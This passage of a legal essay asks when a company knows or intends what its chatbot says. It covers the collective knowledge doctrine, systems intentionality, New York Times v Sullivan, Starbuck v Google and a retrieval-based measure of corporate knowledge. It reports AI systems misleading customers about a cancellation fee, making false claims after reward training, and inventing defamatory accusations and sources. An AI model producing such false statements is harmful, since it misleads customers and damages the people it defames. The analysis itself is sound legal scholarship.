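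Under a strict version of the doctrine, the company would know only the three facts, and the doctrine would be almost useless. Diamantis argues that in practice courts also credit the company with conclusions that follow from the facts. But endless conclusions follow from any set of facts, and no company could draw them all. If judges do not notice that they are drawing conclusions as well as adding facts together, they are unlikely to explain why they attribute one conclusion to the company and not another.

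His solution is to ask how much it would have cost the company to run a system that brought the facts together and put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion, and how common such systems are among similar companies. If the system is cheap and most competitors have one, a court should be more willing to treat the company as knowing the conclusion.

This is sensible, but it makes knowledge look much like negligence, which also depends on the burden of precautions and on what others in the trade do. Critics of the doctrine already worry about that. The Bank of New England complained that the trial judge had invited the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Elliott gives the example of a tax-preparation firm that files a return containing false information. The employee who files it doesn't know the information is false, and the colleague who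 does know is out sick that day. Adding their knowledge together would give the firm a guilty mind because an employee happened to be ill.

The objection is weaker if the law requires more than knowledge. In Bank of New England, the prosecution still had to prove wilfulness, and a colleague being out sick does not amount to flagrant indifference. The danger is greatest under a law that punishes anyone who "knowingly" makes a false statement, because a company could then be guilty solely because of what its innocent employees knew between them.

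### Science Applications

The False Claims Act, a law of that kind, allows the US government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials. SAIC promised that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government argued that SAIC's invoices were therefore false.

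At trial, the judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the total judgment came to about $6.5 million. The jury awarded only $78 for breach of contract, which did not require proof that SAIC had acted knowingly.

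The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, set aside the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Tatel (2010) wrote in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* that the jury instruction allowed the government to prove guilty knowledge from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", a phrase from an earlier Fourth Circuit ruling. Under it, the jury could have found against SAIC even if nobody there knew of both the contract and the conflicting work, and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

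Tatel also considered how Congress had defined "knowingly" in the False Claims Act. The definition covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but Congress did not want to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. Congress had expressly considered executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. The First Circuit had wanted to stop companies from avoiding liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. Under the Act, a court could already do that without combining what different employees knew.

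This still leaves companies open to liability. Tatel wrote that if the government can show that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, it may be able to establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. He also thought there was enough evidence for a jury to find that individual SAIC employees knew about the conflicts. He rejected only the practice of adding together what different employees knew, because it would let a jury infer guilt from scattered facts without asking why nobody had brought them together.

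The Supreme Court took a similar view in a defamation case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Solow cites the case against collective knowledge in *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking stories in its own files. The Court held that the files did not prove the paper "knew" the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind themselves.

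### After 2010

In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *SuperValu*, a False Claims Act case about pharmacy prices, that liability depends on what a defendant actually knew and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have thought. The Court did not decide how to combine the beliefs of different employees.

In criminal law, the doctrine seemed to revive in 2016. A gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals, and in August 2016 a jury convicted it of five safety offences and one count of obstructing the investigation. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) described the conviction as based on "corporate collective knowledge". Solow, a former federal prosecutor, went further and called it the first case in decades to convict a company on a theory of collective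 intent. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) put the maximum penalty at $500,000 per count, so the precedent seemed to matter more than the fine.

PG&E's conviction was a weaker precedent for collective intent than it looked. Before the trial, the judge had allowed the charges to go ahead on the theory that PG&E could be wilful if its employees' combined knowledge showed that it was disregarding a legal duty. But according to Nyquist and colleagues, who cite the court record, his final instructions let the jury find that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Solow had instead described the instruction as allowing the jury to infer wilfulness from the company's legal duty. The court record is the better evidence, and if it is right, the conviction did not rest on collective intent.

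A prosecution of the delivery company FedEx, also in 2016, might have tested the idea outside safety regulation. Prosecutors accused FedEx of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. The judge ruled that the instructions given to the grand jury were not grounds for dismissing the charges, but the case ended before he had to settle the final test for the company's intent.

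Federal prosecutors have since become somewhat less willing to rely on collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individuals' misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In December he and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual. Galeotti allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could change the policy. The policy does not bind customers or consumer agencies that bring civil claims, which are the more likely response to a misleading chatbot.

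### The deployer's two departments

Suppose a customer who paid the cancellation fee has a claim that requires proving what the deployer knew. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the deployer knows about both the fee and the instruction not to mention it, even if its lawyers and marketers have never met.

That is useful to the customer, but it is less than the doctrine would provide in the false-certificate example. Employee A knew what the company had told the agency, because A had told it, whereas no employee may know that the chatbot said "Yes, you can cancel at any time" until someone reads the conversation. To predict from the fee and the instruction that a customer will be misled, someone has to infer that people will ask about leaving without mentioning money, and that the chatbot will not treat this as a question about fees. The developer's testers know something that would make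 the inference much easier, but they work for another company, and whether their knowledge counts is a separate question.

The inference is not difficult, though. A lawyer who knew the terms and read the prompt would probably see the problem within minutes. On Diamantis's approach, the ease of that check would count heavily against the deployer, and more so if similar companies routinely had their prompts reviewed before launch.

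A court that followed Science Applications would instead ask why nobody made the connection. If the company normally sent prompts to its lawyers and somebody forgot this one, that looks like negligence. If a manager kept prompts from the lawyers because the lawyers tended to object, that looks like deliberate ignorance. Solow would say that such a case needs no collective knowledge doctrine, because the manager's decision to keep the company uninformed supplies the guilty state of mind. A company that had never considered checking what its chatbot says about prices would be harder to classify. The customer could argue that the company was reckless, and the company could reply that it was inexperienced.

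Complaints could change the answer, as the union's grievance did in T.I.M.E.-D.C. If 40 customers tell the support team they were surprised by the fee after the chatbot said they could leave at any time, the company gains the third piece of information it was missing, even if the support team doesn't know about the prompt or how to change it. The first customer's claim would still be difficult, like the charge over Nail, but the forty-first customer would have a much better case that the company knew what its chatbot was doing and let it continue.

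Even then, the customer would have proved only that the company knew the facts, not that it intended to mislead. Crudo and Schalkwyk explain the difference by treating knowledge as a matter of quantity and intent as a matter of quality. Employees' partial knowledge can add up to knowledge of the whole fact, but it is hard to see how their innocent aims could add up to a guilty one. The lawyers wanted accurate terms and the marketers wanted a cheerful chatbot, but neither wanted customers to believe that leaving was free. The lack of proven intent matters little for a consumer-protection claim but a great deal for a fraud claim.

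## Can a company commit fraud when no employee meant to deceive?

Nobody at the subscription company wanted customers to believe that leaving was free. English law has long treated that kind of innocence as a serious obstacle to a fraud claim. In the leading case, *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), Strain owned a bungalow and knew that its failing foundations had needed strengthening several times. His estate agent, who knew nothing about this, vouched for the bungalow to Armstrong, who bought it and then found cracks. The person who made the false statement was therefore not the person who knew the truth.

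Mr Justice Devlin found no fraud because the agent believed what he said and Strain did not know the agent was saying it. He reasoned that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. There would have been fraud if Strain had deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers in good faith, because Strain himself would then have been dishonest.

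This argument is stronger than the similar objection to the collective knowledge doctrine, because dishonesty depends on whether a person's words match what that person believes. If one person holds the belief and another makes the statement, there may be no dishonesty.

Parliament later helped buyers like Armstrong. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller must usually compensate a misled buyer unless the seller can prove reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Fraud still matters, partly because a company can't use its terms and conditions to escape liability for its own fraud.

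### When nobody can name the liar

American courts have faced the same problem in lawsuits by shareholders. To win damages for securities fraud, shareholders must prove scienter, which the Supreme Court has defined as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Appeals courts also accept recklessness. *Structural Scienter* (2024), a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, explains that under a 1995 law, shareholders must set out facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement around that point. Of about 6,550 class actions filed between 1996 and early 2024, only nine had reached a trial verdict.

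Early in a lawsuit, shareholders may be able to show that a company's statement was false without knowing who at the company knew it was false. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), which involved a supplier of software and services to insurers, the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. It refused to rely on the combined knowledge of everyone at the company.

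Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated*, gave courts more room to infer fraud. Shareholders of Tellabs, which made equipment for telecommunications networks, alleged that the company had lied about demand. Writing for the Seventh Circuit, Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. A court could infer fraud without knowing who was behind it, because officials senior enough to know the truth would have approved such a dramatic announcement.

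The D&O Diary's *Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux* (2008) described this as a broad concept of "collective scienter". *Structural Scienter* places the Seventh Circuit, with the Fifth, among the courts that attribute individual employees' intentions to the company. The second reading is better, because the General Motors example assumes that there is a liar whom the shareholders cannot yet name. It does not suggest that a company could lie if all its employees were honest.

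The Second Circuit borrowed the example later in 2008, in *Teamsters v. Dynex*, a case about bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. It held that shareholders might be able to show a company's scienter without showing it for any named officer, but found that these shareholders had not done so. Neither the Second Circuit nor the Ninth, which is also open to collective scienter, had relied on the idea to let a case go ahead, as *Structural Scienter* points out, so the circuits differ less in their results than in their theories.

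Posner's inference is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A carmaker's annual sales figure passes through several people before publication, so a wildly false one suggests that somebody lied. But nobody approves each answer a chatbot gives. A model without the real figure could generate a false one, such as a million sales, and the size of the error wouldn't be evidence of what any executive knew.

The Fifth Circuit's test is stricter but may be more useful here, because it helps a claimant identify whom to investigate. It covers people who supply wording for a statement, which could include the marketers who wrote "do not raise fees unless asked". But a court would still have to find that one of them knew the resulting answers would mislead or was reckless about whether they would.

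### Reading intention from a system

The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that a court can find a company's own intentions and knowledge in the systems, policies and practices that the company adopts and uses. Under this theory, which she calls systems intentionality, the court does not need to identify a dishonest employee and attribute that person's state of mind to the company.

Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company has no natural mind, so it needs systems, such as a board of directors or a call-centre script, to coordinate what people and machines do on its behalf. Since a system exists to produce coordinated conduct, Bant reasons, a company that runs one intends at least that conduct. To decide whether the company also intends a particular result, a court examines how the system works.

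Bant also argues that a company must know the critical features its system needs in order to work. Otherwise the right steps would have to happen in the right order by luck. Since that is possible but unlikely, she thinks the company should have the burden of proving an accident or mistake.

She illustrates this with a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The cook may say that someone forgot to cream the butter and sugar, but an observer who looked only at what happened in the kitchen would see a pancake recipe. If the same thing happens every week and the cook never corrects it, the claim of a mistake becomes very hard to believe. The cook can still rebut the inference, for instance by showing that a normally reliable food processor broke down. It does not matter whether a helper who beat the eggs was daydreaming or hoping to ruin the cake.

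The example shows why Devlin's argument does not directly defeat the theory. Bant infers an intention from the recipe in use and attributes it to whoever adopted the recipe, rather than adding the helper's innocent state of mind to the cook's. But fraud requires more than an intention to carry out a process. A claimant must still show that the process reveals an intention to mislead, or indifference to whether its statements are true.

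### Captain Cook College

Australia's High Court considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses. The government paid the college's fees directly. Any student still enrolled on a set date, called the census date, owed the government the fee plus 20%, even if the student never started the course.

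The college used recruiters who worked on commission, and it knew that some might mislead or pressure people. As safeguards, staff phoned new students to check their enrolment, and the college withdrew students who did not engage with the course before the census date. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024) reports that about half the students withdrew in time while these safeguards were in place. In September 2015 the college removed both. Its monthly income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December.

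Australia's consumer regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct, which the country's consumer law prohibits, but did not allege dishonesty. The college argued that it had never intended its recruiters to misbehave. All seven judges found against it, but they wrote six sets of reasons and did not all rely on Bant's theory.

Justice Gordon adopted the theory most fully. She wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems" and that systems are "inherently purposive". Justice Edelman took a similar position, which he called "systems liability". Both found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally, without needing evidence about a responsible individual.

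Edelman and Gordon differed on what makes a system the company's own. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company. Gordon accepted that a system could develop "organically as a practice". Bant prefers Gordon's version, because executives could otherwise disown a practice that the company had trained and rewarded its staff to follow. The difference could matter for chatbots, since employees far below the board often write the prompts.

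The other judges' support for the theory is less clear. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, writes that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning. Bant, who has the most reason to claim their support, calls their endorsement only arguable. So two of the seven judges clearly used the approach, and at most four did.

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot took a more conventional approach in their joint reasons, which *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces in part. They said the trial judge was right to consider why the college had changed its process, what it knew about the risks, and what happened afterwards. The college trained its recruiters to act honestly and required them to do so by contract, but it knew that they might not comply. A deployer could be in a similar position if it adds "always be truthful" to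 a system prompt, sees that the chatbot still makes false statements, and changes nothing.

The case made systems intentionality famous, but the court also used ordinary attribution for one part of it. As the High Court of Australia's *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) explains, the college's parent company was liable because the court attributed to it the knowledge and conduct of Blake Wills, its chief operating officer. Wills had to know the facts that made the college's conduct unconscionable, but he did not have to know that it was unconscionable.

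Gageler and Jagot endorsed the trial judge's view that knowledge, intention and foreseeability were all relevant. The regulator could win without proving that the college wanted its recruiters to mislead people, but evidence of a different purpose could still have helped the college. Some commentators have read the decision too broadly. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, a law firm's summary, states that if a company's system creates a foreseeable risk and that risk materialises, whether the company intended this is "irrelevant".

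Unconscionable conduct is not fraud, but Gordon and Edelman expressed their reasoning in general terms. In an email to other academics, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, Bant (2024) suggested that their reasoning could apply throughout civil and criminal law. She has since acknowledged that the court's endorsement was partial and limited to the issues before it.

A recent case gives some support for extending the theory. The University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026) records that Justice Craig of the Supreme Court of Victoria discussed and approved the theory in April as a way to prove the mental states required for misfeasance in public office. That claim concerns deliberate or reckless abuse of public power, so it is closer to fraud than unconscionable conduct is. Cheong argues that English courts are also moving towards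 reasoning about systems, but his examples are negligence cases about parent companies. They offer little help to someone who has to prove dishonesty in England, where *Armstrong v Strain* still applies.

### Structures that keep people ignorant

*Structural Scienter* proposes a more limited change. It warns that a company can organise itself so that the people who make its public statements never learn the facts that would make those statements fraudulent. This protects the company from liability and makes fraud easier. The note therefore argues that courts should treat a company's structure and its efforts to comply with the law as evidence of its intent, while continuing to look for guilty individuals.

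The note's proposal is partly modelled on the US guidelines for sentencing organisations, which already take compliance programmes into account when calculating a company's "culpability score". Under the proposal, courts would also use similar evidence to help decide whether the company had scienter. An American court might then ask why the subscription company allowed its marketers to write instructions about fees without giving them the terms. This would extend to fraud cases the kind of inquiry into organisational indifference made in *United States v. Bank of New England*.

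The note's justification is deterrence. It argues that companies should bear the social costs of their conduct, but not be punished so heavily that they stop publishing useful information. It gives little weight to compensation because many investors own shares on both sides of a settlement and effectively pay themselves, and because the median settlement recovers less than 3% of investors' losses.

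That reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. When a customer unexpectedly pays 120 euros, the money goes to someone else, and returning it would fully compensate her for the fee. She may not need fraud law to get it back. The deterrence argument still applies if many customers lose too little to sue, because the company may otherwise find it cheaper to keep its departments apart.

### Failure to prevent fraud

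In the United Kingdom, weak precautions against fraud can contribute to an organisation's criminal liability, but they are not a crime on their own. The offence of failure to prevent fraud, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, defined as those meeting at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

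The prosecutor must prove that an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services for the organisation committed one of the listed frauds, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the directors knew about the fraud. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that British duties of this kind can also apply to conduct abroad, which could matter for AI companies based outside Britain.

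Suppose a marketer at a large British deployer dishonestly writes a prompt to hide a fee and bring in more money for the company. The company could be guilty even if its directors had never seen the prompt. Its defence would depend on things such as whether it checked prompts before release, trained the people who wrote them, and reviewed what the chatbot told customers.

The offence applies only if somebody has committed a fraud. If the marketer was honest, it does not apply, however poor the company's procedures were, and a chatbot cannot commit the fraud because it is not a legal person. Parliament made it easier to convict a company for an employee's fraud, but it did not create a way to combine several employees' innocent mistakes into a fraud. A claimant who wanted to do that would need something like Bant's theory.

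### What a reward or a prompt can prove

A reward function is the rule that scores a model's answers during training. A developer chooses this rule, applies it many times and can change it if unhappy with the results. A deployer does much the same with a system prompt. Reward functions and system prompts are both systems in Bant's sense, and they may be better evidence of what a company was trying to achieve than the memories of employees who each worked on a small part.

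Bant argues that the default settings and guiding parameters of automated tools reveal the choices of the company that uses them. This argument works well for a pricing program whose rules somebody wrote, but less well for the billions of numbers inside a language model, which training sets and no person chooses individually. The developer did choose the reward, the training data, the tests and the release date, so a court should look for intention in those choices before looking in the model.

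One way to tell whether a result was intended or accidental is to ask whether the system would still achieve its purpose if nobody were misled. Captain Cook College could not have made most of its extra money without misleading people, because so much of it depended on people who were unsuitable for their courses or did not know they had enrolled. By contrast, an AI system rewarded for reassuring answers can reassure customers with true ones, so the reward alone does not show that the developer wanted false ones.

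The deployer's prompt is more suspicious. "Stress flexibility" is ordinary marketing and could persuade customers who know all the terms. But the only obvious commercial use of "Do not raise fees unless asked" is to keep customers from thinking about the fee while they decide whether to subscribe. The prompt is therefore fair evidence that the deployer intended some customers not to think about the fee, but weaker evidence that it intended them to believe there was none.

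The words "unless asked" are the deployer's best evidence of a mistake. In Bant's terms, the deployer's recipe included a step for telling the truth, and that step failed. Conversation records could test this explanation. If the chatbot disclosed the fee in nearly every conversation about leaving, this answer looks like a fault in a system designed to disclose it. If the chatbot almost never did, the company would have trouble explaining what the exception was for.

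A prompt may also come out of a larger process, such as commercial testing that keeps whichever prompt sells the most. If honest prompts regularly lose and the company can see why, the testing procedure is better evidence of the company's aims than any single prompt.

Krook applies Bant's theory to developers more aggressively. He is concerned with AI agents, which act as well as answer questions, and which might commit crimes by hiring people who do not understand the plan. The harm may come from missing tests, poor data or weak safeguards, and thousands of employees may have contributed. He argues that a developer with a poor safety culture, few standards and no proper testing process has a reckless state of mind. If such a developer releases an agent, a court could infer that it does not intend the agent to have safety features.

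Krook accepts that civil and criminal law would have to change before courts could apply this to developers. Even then, his inference would be incomplete. A developer may have skipped a test because it knew what the test would find or because it never thought of the danger, and only the first is like wilful blindness. A developer may also intend to release an agent without safeguards but neither intend nor knowingly risk the particular crime that follows. The case would be much stronger if the developer had identified the danger and then removed a safeguard to increase sales, as the college did.

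### Side effects and warnings

A developer accused of fraud would probably object that misleading answers are an unwanted side effect of training. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop partly supports this, because the model made more false claims even though nobody had rewarded falsehood itself. Developers often dislike these errors, which can embarrass them and drive away customers. The college, by contrast, removed protections that it knew were working.

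The trial judge in the college case recognised this kind of distinction. He said "the situation would have been quite different" if the college had been trying to protect people from its recruiters and had misjudged how to do it. Gageler and Jagot included that remark with approval in their account of his reasoning. A developer that changed its training to make answers safer and accidentally made them less accurate could reasonably rely on the remark.

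A company whose model answers millions of questions a day can be virtually certain that some answers will mislead someone. An intention to deceive requires something more, such as a plan that depends on the false answers or a refusal to deal with them. Otherwise every developer would be committing fraud, much as every carmaker would intend the crashes that some of its cars will almost certainly be in.

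A company can show intent to deceive by continuing to use a system after a warning. Bant includes a company's reactions in the system that a court should examine, so an error that looks accidental at first may look like policy if it continues for a year. The Sixth Circuit has taken a related approach to securities fraud, under which a company may have scienter if a senior manager tolerated a false statement after the company made it. Releasing a new model every few months would not protect a developer that kept using the same reward and getting the same kind of misleading answer, because the system to examine would be the training process that produced each model.

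A developer would not have a complete defence in showing that every other developer trains its models the same way, either. The trial judge rejected a similar argument from the college, reasoning that widespread exploitation of a badly designed scheme does not excuse any one participant. Common practice may still help a developer show that a problem is hard to fix.

How often the system misleads people also matters, because a company is not liable for deceit if it honestly believes what it says. Suppose a deployer learns that its chatbot wrongly implies that cancellation is free in 60 of every 100 conversations about it, and keeps the chatbot running unchanged. The deployer can hardly claim an honest belief that the next answer will be accurate. It could claim one if the rate were one in 10,000. Between those rates, a court would have to decide when tolerating errors becomes indifference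 to the truth.

The easier a correction is to make, the more a court can infer from delay. A developer may need months to change its training and check that the new model is not worse in other ways, though it can warn its customers sooner. The deployer can add "mention the 120-euro cancellation fee whenever a customer asks about leaving" to its prompt in an afternoon. If it has read 40 complaints and still has not added that instruction a month later, it will struggle to describe the next misleading answer as a side effect.

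## Does information inside the model count as knowledge of the company behind it?

The subscription company may have given its chatbot a copy of the cancellation terms. If so, the chatbot might give the right figure to a customer who asked "What does it cost to cancel?" even though it told another customer she could leave at any time. Models in the MASK experiments also often contradicted their neutral answers when put under pressure.

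A company could be said to know whatever its model can report. One objection is that only people's knowledge counts, so a fact inside a model is like a page nobody has read. A compromise would credit the company only with facts it could retrieve quickly and reliably. Another approach is to consider only what the company's staff knew about how the model tends to behave. The choice matters most in fraud cases and in American defamation cases brought by public figures, because both require proof of knowledge or recklessness.

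### The newspaper's files

The best authority for counting only people's knowledge is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a defamation case about errors in a 1960 newspaper advertisement supporting the civil-rights movement. The advertisement stated that the authorities had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, rather than four, and that armed police had surrounded a college campus, which they had not. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

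The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove knowledge or recklessness. The Court called this "actual malice", though it does not require ill will. It later extended the rule to public figures.

The advertising staff had relied on the good reputations of the people listed as sponsors instead of checking the paper's own files. The Court considered this negligent at most. Stories in those files contradicted the advertisement, but that did not change the Court's conclusion, because Sullivan had to prove actual malice on the part of the people responsible for publishing it.

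A fact inside a model is in a similar position. The company has it, but the people responsible for the chatbot may never have looked for it. A model is even less reliable than the files. A clerk who pulled the right story would have found the truth, but someone who asks a model may get a false answer and need another source to notice the error.

However, the files did not produce the advertisement, whereas the same chatbot can produce both the false answer and the true one. The company therefore cannot blame an outside advertiser. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the statement, but it does not show that anyone there knew the statement was false.

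### Robby Starbuck's suit against Google

A case in Delaware is testing how the *Sullivan* rule applies to AI. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), opens by accusing the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him through its AI products.

Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to the statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Some of the accusations involved an ex-wife who does not exist. He says that the tools also invented their sources. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

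Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Some of his evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the AI's output on these points while arguing that its output about him was routinely false.

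In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Delaware's rules, which require less of a plaintiff than federal courts do, meant she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations for the time being and let the claim proceed if success was possible, even if improbable. She therefore would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately, though she called this theory sensational, a word Calvert (2026) also uses for it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

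The supposed admissions will probably be weak evidence at trial. A chatbot can accurately report how many people received a statement only if someone has connected it to usage records. Without those records, 2,843,917 is the kind of precise, plausible figure that a model makes up. Its explanation of why its makers designed it as they did is also unlikely to be reliable unless its training data or instructions contain that information. Even a correct admission would not solve the *Sullivan* problem, because Starbuck would still have to find the people at Google who engineered the bias. Such an admission might still help his lawyers decide which documents to request.

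His warnings to Google are more promising. In December 2023 he posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February, she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements.

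The court has not seen the letters. Judge Adams thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected the problem but did nothing. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams accepted that Starbuck must eventually prove that the responsible individuals acted with actual malice, and that proving it of Google as an organisation would not be enough. But courts have said very little about who those individuals are when an AI system produces the statement, and she was not convinced that the legal department was excluded.

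If other judges agree, companies could not easily protect themselves by sending every complaint to a department with no control over the model. *Sullivan* would still require a person with a guilty state of mind, but more people could qualify.

Starbuck is suing Google only over the 2025 statements. He uses Bard's earlier statements, including one that linked him to a white supremacist, as evidence that Google had notice. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mistakenly suggests that Google could now be liable for those earlier statements too. The judge also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion. The case can now move to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

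Starbuck had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta but dropped it. In September, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of James Keene's suit against Google to proceed. Like Starbuck, Keene alleges that false statements continued after he complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

### Knowledge as quick and reliable retrieval

In 1960, the newspaper's advertising staff would have needed some time to search the files. A company can now search millions of documents in seconds, so not having looked is a worse excuse. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably the company could establish a fact. He draws on the philosophical theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or a phone can be part of its owner's mind. By analogy, a company's databases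 and AI systems would be part of the company's mind.

Perrier gives each procedure for establishing a fact a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *r* is the chance of an error in finding the relevant documents, *g* is the chance that an AI system misstates what they contain, and *v* is the chance of an error in the final check. *T* is the procedure's expected time, and *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which also depends on the context.

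Suppose the fact is that the subscription company's chatbot often leaves out the fee when customers ask about leaving. Employees could read a large sample of conversations, which would take 72 hours, with a 5% chance of error in choosing the sample and 5% in the final check. Or an AI system could search and summarise the conversations for an employee to check. That would take one hour, with error rates of 5%, 4% and 2%. The invented figures give these scores:

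| Procedure | Reference time of 24 hours | Reference time of 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employees read the conversations | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| AI search with a human check | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.8 and a reference time of 24 hours, the company knows about the omissions if it has the AI search, but not if it has only the employees. With a reference time of 30 days, it knows in both cases. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but a court would still have to choose the threshold and the reference time, which decide the case.

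Perrier uses the scores to distinguish levels of fault. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently good procedure. It has constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known, if it could have run one. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided an easy and nearly certain check. It is reckless if it relied on a system despite having clear evidence that the system was unreliable, and arguably also if it used an untested system where the stakes were high.

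For actual knowledge, he replaces each measured error rate with a cautious upper estimate. One way is to add √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the measured rate, where *n* is the number of test cases and 1 − *δ* is the desired level of confidence. If the AI system's 4% error rate comes from 200 test cases, this adds about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. That adjustment alone lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.78, just below the threshold. With 2,000 test cases, the score would be 0.83.

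So a company that tested its search tool less would count as knowing less, which gives it an incentive not to test. Perrier partly corrects for this by treating a failure to test as possible evidence of recklessness. The formula also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. They may not be if the same model writes the summary and then checks it, since it could make the same mistake twice. In such cases, Perrier recommends measuring the combined error directly.

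He also built a simulation with two imaginary firms and 62 documents, some of which used "market harmony" as a euphemism for price fixing. One firm searched by keyword, and the other searched by meaning and had a language model read the results. He designed the test to produce clear differences, so it illustrates the measure but does not show that real companies' scores would match a court's view of what they knew.

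A bigger difficulty is that a developer whose model has learned from much of the public internet could easily retrieve a great many facts it has no reason to look up, including many that contradict the model's own mistakes. If being able to retrieve a fact counted as actual knowledge, the developer would be lying whenever its model got one of those facts wrong. Perrier avoids this result by requiring the company to have run the procedure. But constructive knowledge is close to negligence, and negligence alone cannot establish fraud or actual malice. His measure is therefore more useful for deciding whether a company's ignorance was reasonable than for proving that it lied.

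It would be most useful after a warning. If the subscription company could have run a one-hour search after 40 customers had complained, it would have a poor excuse for not knowing.

### What the programmer knew

Singapore's Court of Appeal has faced a similar problem with trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded bitcoin and ether on it with a program that set prices automatically. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the program could not get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine disrupted its market, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

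In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. This defence generally required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but the trades were between computer programs, and no human at B2C2 was aware of them when they happened. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had done so knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and meaning to exploit the mistake. He had not, so the defence failed. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

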